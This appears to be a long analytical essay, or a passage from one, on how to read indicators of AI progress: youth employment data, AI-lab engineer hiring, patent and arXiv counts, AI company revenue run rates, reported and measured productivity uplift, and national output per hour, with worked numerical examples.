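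Norway should be a good place to detect an early effect because so many of its workers use AI. But *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that young workers are particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) links the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy, but reports that younger people are losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises.

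### Why the studies differ

Studies disagree partly because some count hires and others count jobs. Suppose a firm employs 100 young people, and each year 40 leave or grow too old for the age group while 40 join. If the firm cuts its hiring by a fifth, to 32 a year, and 40% still leave, it will employ 92 young people after one year, 87 after two and 84 after three. The full 20% fall appears at once in data on hires but only gradually in data on employment. If people also become less likely to leave, so that only 32 go each year, employment stays at 100. The French results resemble this second case.

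The choice of age band also affects the results. The European Central Bank reports that employment growth in the euro area has turned negative among young workers but picked up at ages 25 to 29 (ECB 2026, data to the first quarter of the year). Statistics Canada defines young workers as those aged 15 to 29. If employment were 19% lower only at ages 22 to 25, and that band made up 30% of the wider group, employment across the whole group would be about 6% lower, which is easy to miss in a survey.

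The American payroll sample is also unusual in having few firms with fewer than ten employees and too many exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for the youngest workers was 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, with an interval that includes zero. In the payroll data, it was 13.2 points over the same period. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They disagree mainly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The 19% therefore should not be applied to the whole US economy, but a large gap in white-collar industries is fairly well supported.

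Firms' own accounts do not establish how AI has affected employment. Signal49, a Canadian research organisation, reports that almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI saw no change in employment, but a firm that quietly stopped replacing departing juniors might give the same answer. Firms can also overstate AI's effect. The French Treasury warns that they sometimes use AI as cover for redundancies made for other reasons.

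### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

AI was not the only change affecting young workers around the time of ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates eight months earlier, in March 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed, and higher rates are a leading alternative. If rates were responsible, the gap should be largest in rate-sensitive occupations. But those occupations, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and controlling for rate sensitivity leaves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 points. The control is imperfect because it relies on how jobs reacted to rates before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Stronger evidence against the rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

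Over-hiring during the pandemic is more plausible as a partial cause. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of the fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its level in 2018 and 2019. The reversal was complete by November 2022, so the 19% does not include it.

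Firms that hired too many people might still be hiring fewer than normal. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, thinks Canadian companies hoarded workers after the pandemic and then let demand return to normal. If American firms had kept the people they hired and had no room for newcomers, employment at ages 26 to 30 should look strong in exposed occupations, because people hired at 22 to 25 in 2022 are now mostly 26 to 29. But it is about 5 points weaker than in the least exposed occupations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the result for the youngest workers.

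Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A change in the number of school-leavers alters how many 22-year-olds are looking for work, and Mehdi and Frenette mention rapid demographic change as one complication in Canada. Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same age group removes most of this effect, unless the number of graduates changes differently from the number of other young people, because exposed jobs employ many more graduates. Pandemic schooling may also have left recent graduates less prepared.

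When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9. The control may remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that schools teach. The true effect could lie between the two estimates, or below both if something else, such as changes in remote work, explains the remaining gap. The researchers do not present these figures as causal.

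### Engineers at AI companies

AI companies keep hiring software engineers, and some people take this as a sign that coding is far from automated. They reason that if the models could do the work, the companies with the best models would be the first to stop hiring.

An example shows why this inference is weak. Suppose a software project consists of 100 tasks, and a person does a task for $100 while AI does one for $10. The project costs $10,000 if people do all the tasks and 10 × $100 + 90 × $10 = $1,900 if AI does 90 of them. Customers want more projects at the lower price, and the number of people needed depends on how many more they buy.

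Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand. Halving the price doubles the number of projects if the elasticity is 1, quadruples it if the elasticity is 2, and raises it by only 41% if the elasticity is 0.5. If the price falls from $10,000 to $1,900 and the elasticity is 2, customers buy (10,000/1,900)² = 27.7 times as many projects. Each still needs 10 human tasks, so people do 277 tasks for every 100 they did before.

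| Tasks AI does | Cost of a project | Human tasks if elasticity is 0.5 | If it is 1 | If it is 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | $5,500 | 67 | 91 | 165 |
| 80% | $2,800 | 38 | 71 | 255 |
| 90% | $1,900 | 23 | 53 | 277 |
| 95% | $1,450 | 13 | 34 | 238 |
| 99% | $1,090 | 3 | 9 | 84 |
| All | $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 2, demand for engineers nearly triples as AI takes over most of the work, and it stays above its starting level until AI does almost 99% of the work. If AI's share went from 90% to 99% in a year, a company that had been hiring for years would need 70% fewer engineers. With an elasticity of 0.5, employment would fall from the start.

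Nobody knows which column describes an AI company. Better code lets a company run more experiments and beat its rivals to a release, which suggests a high elasticity. But researchers also wait for scarce computing power, and code is worth little without the chips to run it, so the elasticity could be lower than it seems. Rising revenue also lets a company hire more engineers for reasons unrelated to what its models can do. The example also assumes that people can always do the remaining tasks fast enough and that the company passes its savings on to customers.

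Continued hiring of engineers is good evidence that people still do something valuable, but almost no evidence about how much AI does. Suppose an analyst thinks AI is equally likely to do 30%, 90%, or all of a company's coding. The analyst expects to see the company hiring engineers with a probability of 0.8 in each of the first two cases and 0.1 in the third. Seeing the hiring cuts the probability of full automation from 33% to 6% and leaves the 30% and 90% cases equally likely, at 47% each.

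Hiring is also evidence of what a company expects. Suppose recruiting an engineer costs $60,000, the salary and other costs are $30,000 a month, and the engineer does nothing useful for four months and then does work worth $50,000 a month. The company is $180,000 behind after four months and needs another nine to recover the money, so hiring pays off only if it needs the engineer for at least 13 months. A company that expects to automate the job in two years could therefore still hire today. It could even keep hiring after reaching the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone, at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, if the people it hired still added something to what AI does.

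The split of spending between people and computing is a better indicator than headcount. In the example, people's share of a project's cost falls from 100% to 91%, 71%, 53%, 34% and 9% as AI takes over, whatever the elasticity. (The share happens to match the column for an elasticity of 1.) Analysts should therefore track the ratio of a company's spending on engineers to its spending on AI for coding, if they can see both. Wages and chip rents also affect this ratio, so it needs the same kind of price correction as capital spending. Where accounts don't show the split, the mix of job adverts is a rougher guide. A company that stops hiring junior programmers but keeps looking for people to plan and check large projects is probably handing over routine coding to AI, even if its total headcount grows.

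### Lags

Hiring by AI developers is an early indicator of capability. New researchers take some months to become useful, and the models they help improve come out after that, so a lead of about a year is a reasonable assumption. Job postings from the same developers are a late indicator of automation, since the number of postings may not fall until AI does nearly everything.

Demand for AI skills lags capability by a few months to about three years. Junior hiring slowed within months of ChatGPT's release at firms that advertised for AI integrators, but generative AI took a little over three years to reach two-thirds of the French firms in the Banque de France survey.

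Effects on exposed occupations come last, starting with hiring. Employment follows over the next one to three years as people leave and firms do not replace them. The French firms expect a moderately negative effect on their employment over the next three years, even though they already use AI. Employment figures for 2026 therefore mostly reflect the models of 2023 to 2025. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a two-year lag leaves most of the recent progress out of the job figures.

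## Reading counts of patents and papers

Hiring by AI developers indicates how many people are looking for new methods. Patents and papers record some of the methods those people find, so counts of them are also input indicators. Analysts often use these counts because patent offices and online archives publish decades of data that anyone can sort by country and field.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. A count of AI patents therefore measures how many inventions somebody thought were worth the fees to protect, even if they work badly or nobody will ever use them. It can also miss important advances, because a developer can train the best model without filing anything.

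### From invention to grant

After researchers invent something, their employer files a patent application. The patent office normally keeps it confidential for about 18 months and then publishes it. Examiners can take years more to decide whether to grant the patent.

Counting patent applications by filing date understates recent filings because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after they are filed. Suppose applicants file 30,000 AI patent applications in 2024 and 60,000 in 2025, spread evenly over each year. In early December 2026, an analyst can see only those filed before June 2025, so the count for 2025 is 25,000. Filings appear to have fallen by 17% from 2024 to 2025, although they doubled.

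Counting by publication date closes the gap but makes trends appear later. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, uses this method. It counts patent families, each of which groups all the applications for one invention across countries. Published families in generative AI rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. With the usual delay, applicants filed most of the 2025 families between mid-2023 and mid-2024, so the doubling reflects the rush that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

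Patent grants come later still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, 8.2% more than in 2023, but has no figure for 2025. The speed at which examiners can process applications also limits how fast grants can rise.

Patents therefore cannot show whether AI research sped up in 2026. An application filed in October 2026 will normally appear in April 2028.

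### Secrecy, campaigns and subsidies

OpenAI had 35 patent filings in late 2025. Ping An, a Chinese insurer, had 2,240 patent families in generative AI alone, and the electricity company State Grid had 1,144. Yet OpenAI released 19 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, more than any other organisation in Stanford HAI's list, which uses Epoch AI's selection. WIPO thinks OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. OpenAI's few patents cover product features such as image generation and text editing, not the design of the underlying models. If other leading developers do the same, patent counts are especially likely to miss the most valuable ideas.

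A single company can also distort a country's trend. SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, has 2,985 generative AI patent families, more than any other owner. It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they were published in 2025. Japan's total rose from 398 families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, or 210% a year. Without SoftBank, the 2025 total would be about 860 and the growth 47% a year. Worldwide growth between 2024 and 2025 would drop from 100% to about 85%.

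SoftBank's burst of patents looks like the result of a campaign. SoftBank reports that its employees submitted about 52,000 ideas for using generative AI during a ten-day competition in the spring of 2023. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, also claimed to have come up with more than 600 ideas for inventions with ChatGPT (Dunn 2023, *Masayoshi Son’s inventor complex*). Neither source connects these ideas to the patents, but the dates fit.

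Subsidies are a common reason for doubting Chinese patent counts. *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, argues against the sceptics' view that government money and official targets produce patents without economic value. It cites *AI Patents in the United States and China* by Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), which valued each patent by how its owner's share price moved when the patent became public. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries.

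This is a weak reply to the sceptics because it compares AI patents with other patents from the same country, so the premium would remain even if subsidies had inflated both kinds. Share prices also exist only for listed companies, so for universities and state-owned firms the researchers looked at citations instead. They found that private Chinese firms cite those patents slightly more readily than patents from other private firms. Some of the state-sector patents are evidently useful, but we can't tell from this how many would exist without the subsidies.

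### What counts as an AI patent

Patent offices have no official AI category, so researchers train software to recognise AI patents. Fang and colleagues tested the US patent office's classifier. Only 40.5% of the patents it flagged were about AI, and it flagged only 37.5% of the actual AI patents.

Those two errors can offset each other in the total. If there are 1,000 real AI patents, the classifier finds 375 of them and flags 551 others by mistake, for a total of 926, which looks nearly right. But if the number of real AI patents doubles and the 551 mistakes stay the same, the total rises to 1,301, an increase of 40% instead of 100%. Fang and colleagues built a replacement, a language model trained on patent texts. It finds 91% of the real AI patents, and 97% of the patents it flags are real ones. In the same example, it would show growth of 97%.

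Even a better classifier depends on how AI is defined. Fang and colleagues include machine vision, speech, planning software and hardware, and so count about a fifth of all patents granted in the US and China in 2023 as AI patents. Their total for the two countries, 231,499, is 77% higher than Stanford HAI's worldwide figure for the following year. WIPO's broad AI category has over 435,000 patent families published in 2025, though many are applications that no office has granted. Levels from different sources are therefore not comparable.

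### Patents and models by country

China has had the larger yearly number of AI patents since about 2020. The table sets that lead beside other measures.

| Measure | China | United States | China's figure divided by the US figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of AI patents granted worldwide, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 74.2% | 12.1% | 6.2 |
| AI patents granted by the national patent office, 2023 (Fang and colleagues) | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
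| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 (Stanford HAI) | 29.8% | 51.9% | 0.57 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 30 | 50 | 0.60 |

The number of notable models depends on the date of the data. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web version of the same chapter, lists 35 for China and 59 for the US, but the ratio barely changes. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best US model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7% in March 2026. The model data show nothing like a sixfold Chinese lead.

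Companies show the same mismatch. IBM and Microsoft have the most AI patents in almost every subfield in the US, but neither is among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for notable models in 2025.

### Correcting for quality

Citation weighting counts a patent more heavily when later patents cite it. It reverses the ranking in the table, but the comparison is unfair. The citation counts cover patents granted since 2010, including years when the US share of grants was as high as 42.8%, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country. A fairer method counts only foreign citations, within a fixed number of years after publication.

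Another correction leaves out patents that nobody cites, which Stanford HAI puts at 44% of China's patents and 19% of US patents. If those shares held for the 2024 grants, China's lead would shrink from 6.2 times to 4.3 times.

Patent citations give conflicting evidence on whether US or Chinese inventors learn more from the other. Stanford HAI finds that US filings often cite Chinese patents and that the reverse is much rarer, while Fang and colleagues find that Chinese AI inventors depend on US patents more than the other way round. The disagreement may arise because Fang and colleagues measure how readily inventors cite each other, whereas Stanford HAI reports shares of all citations. Weighting patents by citations also adds to the publication delay. Most AI patents receive their first citation within two to three years, so an application filed in 2023 and published in 2025 may not be cited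 until 2027 or 2028.

A simpler correction is to count only families published in at least two countries, since an applicant who pays for protection abroad probably expects to sell something there. Only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 qualify, partly because Chinese applicants file mostly at home. These international families grew 31% a year, from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, while all families grew 64% a year. Some of that difference will disappear, since applicants often file at home first and abroad later.

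### Papers and cheap writing

Papers appear much sooner than patents. Many researchers post them on arXiv, a free online archive, before journal review. Until recently, the number of papers was a reasonable measure of how much research people were doing, because each paper took weeks to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes for arXiv that there used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers.

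AI has removed that limit. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew 9.6% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026, about 15,700 fewer than it did, a difference equal to 39% of the actual total.

An analyst cannot treat all of these as empty papers. Gault (2026), a reporter for the news site 404 Media, notes that researchers also use language models to analyse data, write code and design experiments, which may produce more real results. But arXiv's moderators also see more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors dividing one study into several articles. Avasthi (2026), who drafted a critique of arXiv's policy with the help of Claude, argues that a large number of papers does not indicate low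 quality, and that small or unfinished results are worth sharing. That may be right, but the typical paper may now contain less research, which is a reason not to compare the 2026 count with the 2016 one.

Several checks can help separate more research from cheaper writing.

| Check | If researchers do more research | If papers are only cheaper to write |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of different authors | Rises with submissions | Rises much less than submissions |
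| Submissions per author | Fairly steady | Rise sharply |
| Growth by field | Follows funding and staff | Fastest where a paper needs no laboratory work |
| Share that moderators reject | Steady | Rises |
| Citations per paper after a fixed time | Steady | Fall |

Evidence from arXiv suggests that the link weakened considerably. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open archives, and the chair of arXiv's advisory council says a small proportion of authors submits many of the low-quality papers. Avasthi points out that submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled, though the other categories together must have grown somewhat less than that, since the total did not quite double. The faster growth in AI is ambiguous evidence, because the field also attracted more people and money in those years.

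Reading a random sample of papers is the most direct test. Suppose submissions grow by 96%, the number of authors grows by 30%, and reviewers who apply the same standard to both years find that the share with a substantial result has dropped from 90% to 65%. The number of substantial papers has then grown by 42%, and the number per author by 9%. The result still depends on the reviewers, who may find it harder to spot a weak paper when a language model has written it well.

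### Changes in the rules

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active ones at a time until it has better moderation tools. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152. October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%.

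The cap may have had little effect because most authors never reached it. It also applies only to the person who submits, so a group can take turns. An analyst should still expect the meaning of the count to change. The monthly total can't exceed twice the number of submitters, so further growth has to come from new submitters or from people who used to submit fewer than two papers a month.

Other rule changes have affected the series. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). A dip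 in its AI papers that winter would reflect the moderators' workload. Analysts should mark such dates on the chart and fit a separate trend on each side, as Epoch AI did for reasoning models.

### Where the effort goes

Counts are more reliable for comparing shares than for measuring speed. If easier writing or a new filing habit inflates every field by the same factor, the factor cancels in the shares. In WIPO's data, large language models rose from 6% of generative AI patent families in 2023 to 37% in 2025, while generative adversarial networks, an older method for making images, fell from 17% to 14%. WIPO suspects that some of the rise is relabelling, with applicants now writing "large language model" where they once wrote "autoregressive model", but that older category was far too small to explain the shift. Patent shares also indicate where the technology is spreading. In China, the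 share of AI patents from outside the pioneering cities nearly doubled over the period Fang and colleagues studied, while US patents stayed concentrated in the established hubs.

Shares by country need more care, because the biases differ between countries. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of AI papers in 2024 to China and 7.3% to the US, but it could not identify a country for 39.3% of them. If the unidentified papers have the same mix as the rest, the true shares are about 29% and 12%. The US share fell by 3 percentage points in a year, but this may only reflect the rise in papers without a known country.

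The 100 most-cited AI papers of each year are harder to inflate. The US contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while China's count rose from 33 to 41. These figures fit the narrow gap between the two countries' best models far better than the patent counts do. But they miss much of what companies know. Industry produced 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 and only six in 2024, although it released over 90% of the notable models in 2025.

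## Using revenue, productivity figures and reported speed-ups

Methods that a company keeps secret don't appear in patents or papers, but they can still attract customers. Forecasters have therefore started to look at AI companies' revenue and at how much AI speeds up its users' work. National output per hour covers far more of the economy than either measure, but it responds much later.

### How companies count their sales

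Anthropic's recognised revenue, which follows accounting rules, was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, takes these figures from the filing for the company's stock-market listing.

Most revenue figures in the news are run rates, which companies typically calculate by multiplying the latest month's sales by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. Sacra, an investment-data firm, estimates a run rate of $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October in its profile *Anthropic*.

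Some companies annualize sales from a quarter or even a single day, and the choice makes a large difference when sales grow quickly. If sales grow tenfold a year, a company whose latest day implies $100 billion a year would report $91 billion based on its latest month and $76 billion based on its latest quarter. A service that charges by use also earns 11% more in March than in February at the same daily sales, because March has three more days.

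Sales through partners cause a bigger discrepancy. Several outlets put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion in September, but the figure became $50 billion in October. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the difference to accounting. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) presented the lower figure as a shortfall against earlier projections, although OpenAI had not lost any sales. Measured the same way, Anthropic leads OpenAI by about $80 billion to $70 billion, rather than $80 billion to $50 billion.

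OpenAI does seem to have missed a target since then. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion.

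The report attributes the two-month plateau partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model in mid-November, so it can explain at most the last two weeks. Competition more likely caused the rest, since Anthropic has won many business customers and Google has been gaining users. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic changes both companies' revenue without changing what either company's models can do. Adding up the sales of all the leading companies removes this effect.

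### From revenue to capability

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, compare revenue with capability for the AI Futures Project. They find that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives a rule for converting one into the other:

change in ECI = 15 × log₁₀(new revenue ÷ old revenue)

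ECI has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the rule matches Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth over the past several years. The rule gives very uneven results when applied to shorter periods.

| Anthropic's sales | Growth | Yearly growth at that pace | ECI points a year by the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold | 12-fold | 16 |
| First to second quarter of 2026 | 144% | 35-fold | 23 |
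| Second to third quarter of 2026 | 47% | 4.6-fold | 10 |
| Run rate, July to October 2026 | 23% | 2.3-fold | 5 |

Something other than AI progress must have moved revenue, because no capability measure shows a slowdown as sharp as the revenue figures imply. Taken literally, the last three rows would mean that progress slowed to about a quarter of its spring pace within half a year. By the same rule, OpenAI would have made no progress in October and November.

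A company's revenue is the product of three factors:

revenue = computing power × share of it sold to customers × revenue per unit sold

A better model raises the last factor, because customers will pay more for the same computing power. But higher margins also raise it, and the other two factors can grow without any change in the model. Suppose a company triples its computing power in a year, sells 60% of it instead of 50%, and earns 25% more on each unit. Its revenue grows 4.5-fold, which the rule converts to almost 10 ECI points, although most of the growth came from having more chips. The rule can also underestimate progress. If the company cuts the share it sells from 50% to 40% to train its next model sooner, it loses a fifth of its revenue just as its progress speeds up.

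Anthropic's filing suggests that a shortage of computing power held back its growth in the third quarter. The company bought computing power on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones, which it probably would not have done if it had spare chips. It gave these contracts and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations as the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Without them, sales would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

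Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out margins and the share of computing power sold, and they adjust for these by judgement. Their median estimate is that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year rather than tenfold. If ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, each tenfold rise in revenue will then correspond to 18 to 21 points. An analyst who kept using 15 points would understate progress by 15–30%.

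Revenue and ECI have both risen steadily over the same years, so a rule fitted to them cannot show whether revenue grew because models improved or because more businesses got used to buying them. A period when the two diverge, such as autumn 2026, is therefore more informative than another year in which both rise. Still, a developer can raise a benchmark score by training on the test questions but cannot raise revenue that way. Revenue is most useful as a check over a year or more. Even if weaker models were the only cause of OpenAI's revenue shortfall, the rule would equate the shortfall to 1.5 ECI points, or about five weeks of progress.

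### What staff report and what a trial measured

Productivity uplift can be studied inside a single company, whereas revenue depends on millions of customers. In April 2026 Anthropic asked its staff how much its model Mythos Preview increased their productivity. The geometric mean of their answers was 4x. A few very high answers, such as "100x", raise a geometric mean less than they would an ordinary average. METR (2026) notes that the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people and that two earlier Anthropic surveys had fewer than 20 respondents each.

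METR has also measured uplift directly, in a randomised trial that it began in August 2025 (METR, 2026). In the trial, 57 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. The trial covered more than 800 tasks.

For the ten developers who also took part in METR's first trial in early 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). These figures correspond to uplifts of 1.22x (1/0.82) and 1.04x (1/0.96). Both intervals include zero effect, but the first trial found that AI made tasks take 19% longer.

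METR thinks the new results are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take 10 hours each without AI. With AI, eight of them take 9.6 hours each and the other two take 2 hours each. The true uplift is 100/80.8 = 1.24x. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR measures 1.04x.

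There were smaller problems too. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR's overall estimate from the trial is a speed-up of about 6%. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), finds that the effect ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the context. With assumptions chosen to favour high speed-ups, it estimates 20% overall. That is still far below 4x, though no reanalysis can include the people who never signed up. The trial also started months before Mythos Preview existed, so the models differed.

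The survey probably errs in the other direction. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Anthropic's staff were also rating their own employer's product, and many people answer such questions by thinking about speed rather than value. Suppose a researcher's important work took 40 hours a week without AI and takes 25 with it. The researcher spends the other 15 hours on extras, such as an interactive dashboard, that would have taken 80 hours by hand but are worth only as much as 20 hours of important work. The speed-up is (40 + 80)/40 = 3x, but the value of the week's work has grown only (40 + 20)/40 = 1.5x.

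Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who know how inaccurate self-reports can be, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

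### Why a biased survey can still show a trend

Lifland and colleagues use the growth of uplift minus 1, the gain from AI. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. As with time horizons, a bias that multiplies every reading of the gain by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but other kinds of bias do.

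| How staff answer | True gain at the start | True gain seven months later | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurately | 0.25 | 3 | 2.0 months |
| Always twice the true gain | 0.125 | 1.5 | 2.0 months |
| Always 0.2 above the true gain | 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.2 months |
| Accurately at first, later three times the true gain | 0.25 | 1 | 3.5 months |

The bias at Anthropic may have changed over time, because excitement about a new model could have inflated the later answers. Noise in the starting figure also matters. If the true starting average had been 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the gain would have doubled every 2.7 months.

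Lifland and colleagues instead correct for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, uses five months and a current uplift of 2x, partly because he defers to other researchers. The group also extrapolates self-reported uplift in its November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), but warns that the reports may overstate it.

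METR's respondents described a much slower trend. Looking back, they put the value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, so the gain above 1x doubled about every seven months. They expected 2.5x in March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. They may remember 2025 poorly, and most of them had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models. But the contrast shows that the trend in self-reports depends on who answers, even if each group's bias is constant.

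Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an uplift that large, if real, would justify radically shorter forecasts, and that better measurement inside companies would be hard but doable. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of progress through productivity gains would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, or around 40x. METR's November assessment that progress at Anthropic was about twice its former rate is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless uplift has risen enormously since April.

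METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, use larger samples, and question managers as well as the people doing the work. It also wants to ask the same people the same questions again, which would show whether they had forecast their own gains accurately.

### More code and finished software

A company can count what its engineers produce instead of asking for opinions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code into the company's shared codebase each day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged.

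Code output can grow much faster than the amount of software shipped. A study that Ars Technica reported in October, summarised by AI Forecast Ledger, found that coding agents produced more code but not more shipped software, because people still had to review the code. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and can review 120. If AI lets it write 800, it can still review only 120, so it ships 20% more. If the reviewers rush, the team may ship more changes, but with more faults.

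Anthropic shows signs of this bottleneck too. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents write. By August, the agents that employees worked with directly were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve. Employees have begun building tools to keep track of their agents.

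The gains may still be real. Anthropic's salespeople closed more sales each and its staff processed more contracts, and neither count depends on lines of code. Output also rose when the researchers followed the same employee over time, so the increase wasn't simply due to hiring better people. But employees adopted new tools while the company was growing very fast, and more demand for Claude would also help a salesperson close more sales.

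Merged code is better evidence than written code because a person or an automated check has accepted it. Features that customers still use three months later would be even better evidence. A wide gap between the amount of code written and the amount of work finished suggests that AI has automated one step of the job and that the next step now limits output.

### Output per hour

National statistics measure finished output by design. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

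AI's effect would be hard to see in this figure. Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined revenue run rate of about $150 billion when both count partner sales in full, and the US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. Even if all their customers were American and got $2 of value for every $1 they paid, the net gain would be $150 billion, or 0.5% of output. That gain would have built up over several years, while many other things also changed productivity.

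Reorganisation delays the effect further, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to redesign its processes and retrain its staff before it sees the benefits. This work is an investment, but national accounts mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, because the accounts then count the extra output but not the investment that produced it.

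Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million a year. The firm moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and measured output falls to $9.5 million. Two years later the new process is ready, all 100 workers are back in production, and output is $11 million. Measured productivity falls 5% and then rises 16%, which looks like a J on a chart. The true improvement was 10%, part of which is a return on the redesign. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would put US total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

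Bontadini and colleagues apply a similar model to AI and find that AI improves faster and faster because it helps its makers build better AI, while the firms that buy it are held back until they reorganise. The gap between what AI could do for a firm and what appears in the statistics can therefore widen even as adoption spreads.

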